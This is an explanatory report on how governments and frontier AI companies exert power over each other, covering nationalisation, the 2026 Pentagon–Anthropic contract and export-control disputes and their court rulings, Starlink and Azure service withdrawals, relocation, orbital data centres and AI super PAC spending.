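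The government might want only a copy of the model weights, which would leave the company with the originals. The Supreme Court ruled in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment, so the government would probably owe compensation for copying secret weights. The amount is hard to guess. The company might struggle to prove a large loss if the copy never leaked and it kept all its customers.

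A court order also protects model weights less than it protected the steel mills, which Truman could return in much the same condition. Officials who had copied a model could be using it within days, and if a judge ordered them three weeks later to delete it, it would be difficult to check that they had.

### Soft nationalisation

Since outright seizure is so difficult, a government is more likely to gain control over a company's decisions bit by bit while leaving it in private hands. This is called soft nationalisation. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes it as a ladder with three stages before a full takeover:

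- Visibility: companies report on their models and large computing sites, and officials test the models.
- Conditional permission: the government has a say in who may use certain models and whether developers may release the weights.
- Operational integration: companies develop classified models, depend on military contracts and reserve computing power for the state.

The executive order that Trump signed on 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, belongs mainly to the first stage. He had postponed a nearly identical draft in late May. The order told officials to design a voluntary framework for models with advanced hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, uses classified tests to decide which models qualify. A developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before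 sharing the model with other "trusted partners", chosen jointly by the developer and the government. The order states that nothing in the section on this framework authorises compulsory licensing of new models.

OpenAI said within days that it would take part. The administration finished the framework by 3 August, and the companies that discussed it at the White House agreed to it, according to Fortune (2026). The administration does not plan to publish the framework. The threshold for including a model is classified, so outsiders cannot tell which models the government has seen or whether any company has held one back.

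The order's "voluntary" terms also give companies limited protection, because they rule out a licence requirement only under the order's own section on frontier models and leave officials' other legal powers intact. Ten days after Trump signed it, the government issued its compulsory order to Anthropic. Several AI executives reportedly now believe that the government expects early access to their models whether or not any rule requires it. A company that depends on export licences and federal contracts has good reason to meet that expectation.

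The Cairo Review argues that the United States is far from formal nationalisation but already well into soft nationalisation. It lists four events that could push the government to take more control: a model with plainly dangerous abilities, a major advance that officials learn about too late, military dependence on frontier models, and a Chinese breakthrough. However, government control has loosened as well as tightened, often depending on who was in office and on recent events. Trump abolished Biden's compulsory reports and has now ruled out nationalisation, and the restriction on Anthropic's models was temporary.

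### What seizure would not deliver

Truman's order left the presidents of the steel companies running their own mills as managers for the government. An AI company would be harder to run without its existing staff, because much of what they know is not written down. The government could not order them to stay, because the Thirteenth Amendment forbids forced labour. California, where most of the leading developers are based, also does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor.

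In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, a former technical employee of a frontier AI company, imagines a dispute between such a company and the government. The government first obtains the company's current model, which falls behind the best within three months. It then demands the newest model, but the company has trained it to refuse some military requests. When the government forces the company to retrain it, the engineers take twice as long as usual, and three or four of the most important ones leave. Investors become nervous, and the company can no longer pay for the computing power it has promised to buy. The government rescues it in return for seats on the board, but new security rules slow the work further, leaving the government in control of a company that has lost its lead.

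This is one invented scenario, and its author chose each step, but some real events support it. In 2023, OpenAI's directors backed down when their staff threatened to leave. Meta offered some researchers tens of millions of dollars and, in jhallard's judgement, still did not catch up with the leading developers, so money alone may not replace a team that works well together.

However, this outcome is worse for the company than for the state. If the lead passes to another American developer willing to work with the military, the government has lost one supplier but shown the others what happens if they refuse. By February 2026 other leading companies had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work. Jhallard's argument is stronger against seizing the whole industry, because no willing domestic competitor would be left to take over.

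If the US government seized an AI company that rents its data centres, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, it would get leases and large bills, and would still need the cloud providers' cooperation. It could requisition the data centres too, if Congress allowed it. jhallard estimates that reassigning existing computing power takes weeks, provided that the new user knows how to run it, whereas new chips take months or years to arrive. Most advanced AI chips are made in Taiwan, where an American seizure order has no force. Foreign customers might also leave the seized company, and some would probably turn to Chinese open-weight models.

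### Should the public own AI companies?

In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) argues that the state should take over AI companies without paying their owners. He calls AI a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of a few untrustworthy people, and cites an Anthropic researcher who put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. The public cannot see inside the companies to judge whether such warnings are sincere or meant to attract investors. Ackerman sees this as a struggle over sovereignty, meaning who has the final say over a country, and thinks the people must win it.

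He names the DPA as the means, but the Act no longer contains a power to seize property, and the Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking property without compensation. Sanders's tax is a more plausible legal route to a similar result, since Congress can tax without paying compensation. The companies would certainly argue that a tax of half their shares was effectively a seizure.

In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer argues against every form of government ownership, including small stakes and profit-sharing, which he calls "soft" nationalisation. He thinks a society discovers which ideas work through competition. If the government owned AI companies, he argues, officials would have to decide which firms and technical approaches deserved support, and they would gain influence over a technology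 that people use to speak and to find information. He would rather the government raise money through broad taxes and deal with harm through rules that apply to everyone.

Ackerman's best reply is that trial and error works well when a failed experiment mostly hurts the company that tried it. If a model helps someone attack a hospital or start an epidemic, the mistake harms other people, and competition may encourage companies to take more such risks. Thierer's best reply is that confiscation would give the supposed weapon of mass destruction to the government, including the security agencies whose closeness to the AI industry already worries Ackerman. David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, raised a similar objection to Sanders's plan, warning that nationalisation would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" and could end in Chinese-style surveillance.

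Thierer's reply is strong against confiscation by the president, who would then control both the companies and the agencies that are supposed to restrain them. It is weaker against a fund whose votes belong to citizens, though politicians would still write the fund's rules. His own alternative, general rules, would work only if the government were willing to pass them, and Trump told TIME that he still opposed regulating AI because it could put companies out of business.

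## What happened when the US government and Anthropic clashed in 2026?

The US government and Anthropic had two separate disputes in 2026. In February, the Pentagon demanded the right to use Anthropic's model Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon excluded it from military work but never obtained the contract it had asked for. In June, the government got its way immediately when an export-control order led Anthropic to switch off its two newest models for 18 days.

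### The contract dispute

The Pentagon included Anthropic in a $200 million AI contract in July 2025 and then tried to expand the relationship. Anthropic relaxed many of its usual terms for national security work, but its contracts still banned using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Lethal autonomous warfare would mean letting Claude pick a target, decide that the conditions for attacking it were met, and launch the weapon.

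In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. That month an Anthropic executive questioned how a military contractor had used Claude in an operation abroad. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) links the executive's questions to press reports that Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir, a software company that works for the military, about the use of Claude in the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Anthropic suggested that the Pentagon had misunderstood the exchange.

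Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him three days to accept the new term. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day Hegseth announced on social media that he would exclude the company, and that no military contractor, supplier or partner could do any commercial business with it. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two different laws, and on 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Claude within 180 days, by 2 September.

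Anthropic argued that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that mass domestic surveillance violated fundamental rights. Amodei said that the Pentagon had the right to choose its supplier and offered to help it switch to another.

The Pentagon argued that a private company should not decide what the armed forces may do within the law. Hegseth said that Anthropic wanted a "veto power" over military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, wrote in a memorandum that Anthropic could change the model's guardrails and weights. He added that the company's questions about the operation abroad made him doubt that its software would keep working when the military needed it.

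Whether Michael's worry is justified depends on how Anthropic restricts Claude. The two bans were promises in a contract. Judge Rita Lin, who heard one of the resulting lawsuits, found that once the Pentagon had deployed the model, Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the Pentagon was using it. But Anthropic also trains Claude to refuse some tasks, and judges in the other lawsuit noted that Claude had refused requests from government users more than once. A model that refuses an order in the middle of an operation endangers the people relying on it.

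Signing the new contract term would not have removed that danger, because the model's trained refusals would have remained until Anthropic changed them. The Pentagon's better argument was about trust, since a supplier that accepted "all lawful uses" would have had a duty to fix such refusals, while one that rejected the term might add more in the next version.

### Why there were two lawsuits

Anthropic sued twice on 9 March because Hegseth had relied on two laws, and Congress had assigned challenges under them to different courts. Section 3252 of the US military code covers sensitive military systems. A company can challenge a designation under it in an ordinary federal trial court. Anthropic did so in San Francisco, where it also challenged the president's order to the agencies and Hegseth's ban on business with contractors. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 covers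 information technology across the government. Only the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) can review a designation under that Act.

The two laws define a supply-chain risk differently. Section 3252 describes the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function to it or otherwise "subvert" it. The 2018 Act refers to "any person" instead, and its list of harmful acts ends with the broader phrase "otherwise manipulate", though the manipulation must serve to spy on, deny, disrupt or otherwise manipulate the product's use.

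### Judge Lin's ruling

In San Francisco on 26 March, Lin suspended the main measures. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* quotes her as writing that the Pentagon "could just stop using Claude" if it was worried about its chain of command. She thought the measures looked designed to punish Anthropic.

She made the relief permanent on 27 August, ruling for Anthropic on every claim except that Trump had exceeded his own authority. She found that a supplier that openly insists on contract terms does not pose the kind of risk section 3252 describes. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism, and wrote in a passage quoted by the Daily Journal that national security "is not a blank check" for punishing critics. She found that the government had violated the Fifth Amendment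 as well, by acting without giving Anthropic enough notice or a chance to respond.

*The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that Lin's order cancelled the section 3252 designation and Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic, which she called a "secondary boycott". The order also blocked several agencies from carrying out the wider blacklist. It protected Anthropic from punishment, but expressly left the Pentagon free to drop Claude and choose another supplier.

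### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The judges in Washington were more cautious, and on 8 April they refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 Act while they considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing how the military obtains AI during a war.

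On 25 September the judges upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the 2018 Act does not require a bad motive, writing that the test was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". To "manipulate" a product can mean to control it skilfully, and to "deny" a function can mean to decline to provide it. On this reading, Anthropic fits the definition because it trains Claude to decline certain tasks, even if its intentions are good.

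Anthropic had answered that it has no remote switch for turning Claude off. The majority replied that the company shapes each new version through training and that the Pentagon cannot keep using an old version forever.

The 2018 Act also requires an agency head to find that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. Anthropic could have argued for a narrower exclusion, limited to the uses that worried the Pentagon. The majority accepted that Hegseth could prefer a "clean break" because examining every use of Claude by every contractor would be slow and expensive. This makes the requirement fairly weak, since a narrow measure almost always takes more work than a total ban.

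The Act normally requires an agency to notify a supplier before acting, although the agency can delay notice if national security is urgently at stake. Hegseth had claimed urgency. The majority did not need to decide whether he was right, because Anthropic had since received the Pentagon's reasons and replied to them, and Hegseth had refused on 3 June to reconsider. The majority concluded that an earlier hearing would have made no difference.

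Katsas agreed that the Constitution protects Anthropic's campaigning for AI safety as free speech, but found that the campaigning had not caused the exclusion. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces his argument, which is based on the order of events. Anthropic had campaigned since its founding, and Amodei had published a long essay in January calling for limits on AI weapons in democracies. The Pentagon still kept negotiating, and acted only after Amodei refused the contract term.

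### The dissent

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson thought the majority had misread the word "manipulate". It comes at the end of a list that includes "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and she argued that it should be read in light of those terms. On her reading, the Act covers deliberate subversion by deceptive means, not a contractor that openly enforces restrictions the government dislikes. She would have decided the case for Anthropic on this ground, so she did not rule on free speech.

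She also warned that any company replacing Anthropic would have to accept the defence secretary's demands or risk being designated a threat to national security too. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group that had joined a brief supporting Anthropic, made a similar complaint. In CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), its lawyer Burke Kappler argued that the majority had turned a protection against foreign espionage into a way to pressure contractors.

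The wording partly supports each side. Congress attached "maliciously" to only one item in the list, which suggests that the others do not all require malice. But if "manipulate" simply means "control", the definition covers almost every AI developer, since they all train their models to refuse some requests. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May. That description applies equally to the models of Anthropic's competitors. Under the majority's reading, the Pentagon's need for suppliers may restrain it more than the Act does.

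Anthropic lost despite broad support. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) lists 15 outside briefs supporting the company, including briefs from 149 former judges, retired military leaders, Catholic theologians, and employees of OpenAI and Google. One outside brief supported the government.

### How both rulings can stand

The rulings do not conflict on what the two laws mean. The D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of section 3252, because that law defines risk more narrowly. A supplier can therefore pose a risk under the other law but not under section 3252.

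The rulings are much harder to reconcile on free speech. Hegseth made both designations on the same day over the same refusal, but Lin found that he was retaliating against a critic and the D.C. Circuit found that he was not. Part of the explanation is that the D.C. Circuit majority considered only the exclusion from the supply chain, while Lin also considered a broader restriction on Pentagon contractors. The refused contract term is a plausible reason for removing Claude from military systems, but it doesn't explain why a company that builds aircraft for the Pentagon should have to stop using Claude in its civilian business.

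Both orders apply because neither court has authority over the other. Appeals from Lin's court go to a different appeals court, the Ninth Circuit. The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and the work contractors do for it, but it cannot use section 3252 or Hegseth's announcement to stop contractors from dealing with Anthropic elsewhere. Government lawyers had already partly retreated from that announcement. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, they conceded in Lin's court that contractors could use Claude for other customers' work, and even to write software for some military systems, without breaching the section 3252 designation.

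The government has appealed against Lin's March order and could also challenge her August judgment. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the other case, which was still open in mid-November. Its petition argues that the majority gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably take the case, since it has reversed decisions that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small basis for a forecast, but they show that the September ruling may not last.

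By then the administration was divided over whether to trust Anthropic. In early September the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that the company was "back on the right side" and that "we trust Anthropic". A day later Michael replied on X that it was still a supply-chain risk, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*.

### What each side lost over the contract

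The Pentagon could quickly end its own purchases and keep Claude out of its contractors' military work. The formal designation came a week after Hegseth met Amodei. Anthropic took 17 days from filing its lawsuits to win its first court order, which did not affect the designation under the 2018 Act. In theory, Anthropic could have hurt the Pentagon by withdrawing Claude overnight while US forces were using it in the war with Iran. It gave up that threat by offering a smooth transition. An abrupt withdrawal would also have confirmed the Pentagon's claim that the company was unreliable.

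The Pentagon acted quickly and, as a result, lost a model its staff relied on. It required Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months while forbidding other contractors to use it. Anthropic's lawyers called this a contradiction, since a product that threatens national security should not be safe to keep for half a year. The Pentagon could reasonably answer that removing Claude suddenly would have been even riskier, but in that case the danger was hardly urgent enough to justify acting before Anthropic had a hearing.

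The 180-day transition period was longer than the three months ASIS International thought a replacement would take, and other leading companies had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work by February. It is less clear how well the military replaced Claude in classified work, where a new supplier needs security approval. The best indirect evidence that losing Claude did not badly damage operations is that Michael still defended the designation after the 180 days had run out. If it had, the Pentagon would have had a strong reason to settle, and Lutnick's friendlier words would have given it an easy opportunity. This is only an inference, because the Pentagon might have put up with a worse tool to avoid backing down in public.

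Anthropic says that the designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business and damaged its reputation, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The company had a reason to give a high figure, since it needed to convince judges that the harm was serious, and its evidence in court concerned contracts that customers might cancel. The direct loss was small, because even the full $200 million contract would have been less than 0.5% of a year's revenue at the rate Anthropic had reached in May. Hegseth's ban on all business between Anthropic and military contractors was the greater danger, because so many large American companies do some work for the Pentagon, but Lin suspended it within a month.

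Investors did not treat the designation as a serious threat to the company. Anthropic sold about $81 billion of shares on 19 November, eight weeks after losing in Washington, and ended its first day of trading worth roughly $1.75 trillion, as the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The sale shows that a frontier AI company can defy its own country's military, lose in court and still raise more money in a day than most governments spend on defence in a year. Its shares might still have sold for more without the dispute.

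Neither side had a decisive advantage over the contract. The Pentagon did not get Claude without the two bans, and Anthropic could not keep the Pentagon as a customer on its own terms. Both could bear the loss because the Pentagon had other suppliers and Anthropic had other customers.

### The export-control order of 12 June

Anthropic released two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June. Three days later, the US government issued a directive barring all foreign nationals from using them. The company said it disagreed but disabled both models for every customer. Its public statement discussed attempts to get around Fable 5's safeguards, which suggests that the strength of those safeguards was part of the dispute. The government lifted the order on 30 June.

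Anthropic probably cut off Americans, which the order did not require, because it could not reliably separate them from other users. An online service can usually detect which country a customer is connecting from, but not the customer's citizenship, and the order also covered foreigners inside the United States. Checking everyone's citizenship would have taken far longer than the few hours in which Anthropic acted, so switching the models off was the only way to comply immediately without mistakes.

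The government was much stronger in this dispute. It could stop two products with one letter. Anthropic could go to court, but judges have limited power to review export controls. The export order ended after 18 days, and Anthropic had needed almost that long to win its first court order against the Pentagon, under laws that gave judges more room to intervene. Even a judge willing to suspend the export order might have done so too late to matter.

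The order hurt both sides. Anthropic lost nearly three weeks of sales of its best models just after their launch, when customers decide whether to switch, though it could still sell its older models. The government lost little directly, but the order, which was meant to exclude foreigners, also cut off American businesses and researchers. They could use competitors' models or an earlier version of Claude, so the harm was bearable for a few weeks. It would have grown if the order had lasted and foreign competitors had caught up. American customers can also complain to Congress, which gave officials a reason to settle quickly, though they may have had other reasons to lift the order.

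The June order also gave officials more leverage to win other concessions than the Pentagon's exclusion did. Anthropic could survive without military contracts, but not for long without permission to release new models, because its customers would have moved to competitors that kept improving theirs. An export order that lasted a year would therefore have threatened the company far more than the supply-chain designation.

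### How far the two cases can be generalised

Both disputes involved Anthropic, which is an unusual company. It describes its restrictions on use as part of its founding purpose, so giving them up would have upset its staff and damaged its reputation as a safety-minded developer. Other companies accepted similar terms without a public fight, so anyone who studies only Anthropic will overestimate how often companies refuse.

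The government's conduct was also unusual. Reuters called the designation unprecedented, and a different defence secretary might have quietly let the contract end. The D.C. Circuit cited the war with Iran as a reason for leaving the designation in place in April, and the same judges might be less deferential in peacetime. A country with no frontier developers of its own would have had no substitutes to turn to in March and no company under its jurisdiction in June.

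The difference between stopping a service and obtaining one probably applies more widely, because it depends less on American law. Excluding Anthropic did not make its engineers willing to supply what the Pentagon wanted.

But the two cases also differ in the laws officials used. In June they used export controls, while in March they relied on procurement laws, which cannot force a sale. The Pentagon might have done better with a priority order under the Defense Production Act. It chose to exclude Anthropic instead, so no court has decided whether the government can make an AI company supply a model without its usual restrictions.

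## How can private owners bend a government to their will?

A private owner can pressure a government by withdrawing a service, leaving the country, or paying to influence who makes the law. Withdrawing a service is the quickest, and private owners have done so or threatened to in recent disputes with Ukraine, the United States and Israel.

### Withdrawing a service

Ukraine's army has depended on Starlink, the satellite internet network of Musk's company SpaceX, since soon after Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022. That September, Ukrainian troops were trying to surround Russian forces near Beryslav, a town in the southern Kherson region, when their connections failed. Three people familiar with the matter said Musk had told a senior SpaceX engineer to shut down coverage there, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Musk ordered Starlink shutdown during Ukraine's 2022 Kherson counteroffensive,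 Reuters reports*. RBC-Ukraine reported that SpaceX staff deactivated at least a hundred terminals. Euromaidan Press' *Musk orders Starlink shutdown near Kherson in 2022* attributes the order to Musk's fear of nuclear escalation.

The encirclement failed, and Ukraine retook Beryslav only in November. All three articles summarise the same Reuters investigation from July 2025, so they do not confirm one another. The investigation relied on unnamed sources, and SpaceX called the reporting inaccurate without explaining what was wrong.

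The accounts of Crimea are more confused. Walter Isaacson's biography *Elon Musk* (2023) originally said that Musk had secretly ordered engineers to turn off Starlink coverage near the Crimean coast, stopping a Ukrainian sea-drone attack on the Russian fleet. Musk replied that Starlink had never worked there and that he had refused an urgent Ukrainian request to switch it on. Isaacson then accepted this version. Musk also said that US sanctions barred SpaceX from serving Crimea without official approval, and that he would have obeyed a presidential order to turn on coverage. If that is true, the US government could have overruled him but did not try.

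In both versions, Ukraine did not get the service it wanted. But refusing to extend a network is different from cutting off soldiers already using it, and only the Kherson report accuses Musk of cutting them off. Ukraine kept using Starlink because it had no comparable network to switch to. In 2023 the Pentagon began paying for some of the service, which made SpaceX answerable to a customer that could punish it. In February 2026 SpaceX and Ukraine's defence ministry limited service in Ukraine to registered terminals, which cut off Russian units that had been using smuggled ones. Russia had no contract to enforce and no equivalent network.

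The United States could threaten SpaceX with much more than Ukraine could. On 5 June 2025, during a public quarrel with Musk over a budget bill, Trump suggested saving money by cancelling the government's contracts with Musk's companies. Musk replied that SpaceX would immediately begin retiring its Dragon spacecraft. Dragon was the only American vehicle regularly taking astronauts to the International Space Station, because Boeing's Starliner had developed faults on its first crewed flight. Without Dragon, NASA would have had to rely on Russia for seats.

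Neither Musk nor Trump carried out his threat, which would have badly hurt his own side. Musk took his back within hours, after a stranger on X advised both men to cool down, and NASA lost no flights. The Wall Street Journal reported that officials reviewed SpaceX's contracts and found most of them too important to the Pentagon and NASA to cancel.

Microsoft withdrew a service, but its customer could replace it. On 6 August 2025 The Guardian reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Microsoft (2025) announced a formal review nine days later and said its standard terms forbid storing data obtained through mass surveillance of civilians. On 25 September Microsoft stopped the unit from using some of its services, according to SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft blocks Israeli military’s access to some cloud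 services* (2025).

The unit, known as Unit 8200, had already moved its data from Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands, probably to Amazon's cloud, JNS reported. Amnesty International pointed out that Microsoft also continued to supply other products to Israel's defence ministry. So Microsoft enforced its rules on its own machines but probably did not stop the surveillance. Neither side had to give way, and the ban had no end date.

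### A worked example

Suppose a company threatens to stop serving a government unless officials drop a planned rule. The numbers in this example are invented. If the service stopped, the government would lose 2 units of value a month for the six months it needs to replace the supplier. The company would lose 1 unit a month for the six months it needs to find other customers, plus a one-off penalty of 10 units for breaking its contract. If officials dropped the rule, the government would lose 8 units and the company would gain 8.

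If the company withdrew and the government held out, the government would lose 2 × 6 = 12 units and the company would lose 1 × 6 + 10 = 16. The government would rather lose 8 by dropping the rule than lose 12. But the company would have to incur a penalty of 10 to gain something worth 8, so officials have good reason to think it is bluffing.

Now suppose a second supplier can take over within a month. The government would lose only 2 units by holding out, much less than the rule is worth to it, so the threat fails even if officials believe it. If there is no second supplier but the government cannot enforce the penalty, the threat works. The company would lose 6 units at most, and just 1 if the government gave in after a month.

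| Time to replace supplier | Penalty enforceable? | Government's loss | Company's loss | Does the threat work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | Yes | 12 | 16 | No, the company is probably bluffing |
| One month | Yes | 2 | 16 | No |
| Six months | No | 12 | 6 | Yes |
| One month | No | 2 | 6 | No |

The threat also weakens with time. After two months without the service, the government has only four months left to wait for the new supplier. It would lose 8 units by waiting, the same as by dropping the rule, and from then on it loses less by waiting. A government with two months of spare capacity therefore has a strong defence, even if a full replacement takes much longer.

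Ukraine in 2022 fit the third row. NASA was closer to the first row. Israel was closest to the last row, if the reports about its data are right.

In real disputes, unlike in the example, losses are rarely the same every month. An army in the middle of an attack can lose more in a day than in a quiet month. A government that gives in may also agree to waive the penalty, and a company that expects this will not fear the penalty. Criminal charges brought by independent prosecutors are harder to bargain away than a contractual fine.

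### Leaving the country

Money is much easier to move than an AI company. Shareholders can sell in seconds, and a billionaire can change his legal residence in weeks. Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who control Google's parent company, reportedly left California ahead of a vote on a proposed one-time tax on billionaires' wealth, but Google's headquarters and engineers stayed. The measure was trailing the day after the November 2026 election, according to *‘This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics’* (Gioino, 2026). Leaving the United States is harder than leaving a state, because the federal government taxes its citizens wherever they live, and rich people who give up their citizenship may have to pay tax on gains on assets they have not sold.

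An owner who moved abroad would need a new data centre with land, cooling and a large supply of electricity, and connecting one to the grid can take years. Exporting advanced chips to many countries requires a licence from the government the owner is trying to escape. Model weights could be sent abroad in hours, but the June 2026 order against Anthropic showed that the US government will use export controls on models too. Employees would need visas and might not want to uproot their families, and competitors would quickly hire many of those who stayed.

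The delay from rebuilding abroad could by itself ruin a frontier AI company. The leading developers are only months apart in computing power, so one that spent a year rebuilding would probably lose its place among them. A company that rents its data centres could move faster by signing a lease elsewhere. But little of the world's computing power is outside the United States and China, and American cloud providers own many of the largest sites in other countries.

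Companies can also threaten to stop serving a market, which doesn't require moving their offices. In May 2023 Sam Altman said that OpenAI might stop operating in the European Union if it could not comply with the planned AI Act. Two days later he said the company had no plans to leave. By leaving, OpenAI would have given up hundreds of millions of potential users to its competitors.

A company's threat to build its next data centre elsewhere is more believable, because doing so costs it much less. The threat works only on a government that wants the data centre. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that American voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures in November 2026. The morning after the vote, Goldman Sachs warned investors that temporary bans could affect about 45% of the planned growth in US data centre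 capacity, according to *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026). Companies may respond by building in friendlier states or abroad, but that would give the voters what they wanted.

### Computing in orbit

Musk responded to the ballot results by writing that data centres in space were "looking pretty appealing right now". Satellites in a suitable orbit get almost constant sunlight, and they need neither a grid connection nor the consent of neighbours. Several companies have begun work on the idea. The start-up Starcloud launched a satellite carrying an Nvidia H100 chip in November 2025. The same month Google announced Project Suncatcher, under which it plans to put two prototype satellites into orbit by early 2027. SpaceX asked the Federal Communications Commission in January 2026 for permission to launch up to a million satellites for computing, and it merged with xAI a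 few days later.

Cooling is one of the main difficulties for data centres in orbit. Space has no air or water to carry heat away, so a satellite has to radiate it from large panels. A radiator panel at about 27 °C sheds roughly 800 watts per square metre from its two sides. A 100-megawatt data centre would therefore need about 120,000 square metres of radiator panels, the area of 17 football pitches, in addition to its solar panels. Hotter radiators could be smaller, but the chips would have to tolerate the heat. Failed chips would also be hard to replace. Google's researchers thought launch prices might fall enough by the mid-2030s to make the cost of launching a data centre comparable to the cost of electricity for one on the ground.

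An owner who moved equipment into orbit would still be subject to the law. Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the country that registers a satellite keeps jurisdiction over it, and governments must authorise and supervise what their companies do in space. An American company needs a US licence to launch, even from abroad, and permission to use radio frequencies. Its managers, customers and ground stations would still be on Earth. Moving to orbit would free a company from county planners and local voters but make it more dependent on the national government, which could refuse to license its next launch.

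The police would find it harder to seize a data centre in orbit than one in Virginia. But they could still arrest the person who gives it instructions, or order the company to turn it off. SpaceX would gain the most from a move to space because it owns the rockets, while its competitors would have to buy launches from it or wait for another launch company to catch up.

### Spending on elections

Owners who cannot easily leave a country have a stronger reason to influence its laws. In the United States they can give money to super PACs, political committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections (Sataua, 2026, *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*). That is about one ten-thousandth of what Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft planned to invest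 that year, so the industry could afford to spend far more.

The industry was divided over how AI should be regulated. The largest network, Leading the Future, supports light regulation and a single national standard that would override state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of an investment firm, gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million. Its main opponent, Public First, which Anthropic backs, supports stronger safeguards.

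Their biggest fight was in June, in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th District in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Together they put nearly 30% of the $79 million into this seat. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, whom no AI company had spent much to elect. Fortune (2026) reported that Lasher used his victory speech to tell the two companies behind the spending that he would not be "taking my cues from either of you". He later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies, so Leading the Future had defeated a co-author of a law it disliked but had not elected an ally.

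Super PACs can try to influence AI policy without mentioning AI in their ads. In the Illinois primaries in March, ads from AI and cryptocurrency groups were mostly about fighting Trump and supporting liberal policies, and only occasionally mentioned the groups' industries (Fortune, 2026). Such ads can help a candidate win, but they leave voters with no opinion on the industry's demands. Some voters still learned who had paid for the ads and made it an issue in the campaign.

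According to an article reproduced by the Office of Rep. Lieu, a Democratic congressman, Leading the Future had supported 28 candidates in the primaries, of whom 25 had won, one had lost and two had yet to face voters. A high success rate is weak evidence of influence if a group supports candidates who would have won without it. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, showed this for Fairshake, the main cryptocurrency network, which reported wins in 86 of its 93 races. Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

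The AI groups did poorly in competitive general election races. Two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost by about four percentage points to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". The network spent most of its other general election money on safe seats. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that the side backed by the industries lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called that involved AI or cryptocurrency money. The $250 million covers both industries, and cryptocurrency groups spent most of it.

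These defeats do not prove that voters were rejecting AI money, because the Democrats won by so much that many Republicans would have lost whoever supported them. In Florida's 25th District, Public First supported the losing Republican and Leading the Future the winning Democrat, so the result followed the national trend more closely than either network's position on AI. Public First also supported a losing Republican in Alabama, though it was on the winning side in Colorado and Nebraska. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) notes that fewer than 0.5% of voters in a New York Times/Siena poll named AI or data centres as the most important issue for their vote. The ballot measures are clearer evidence of public opinion, because people voted directly on data centres.

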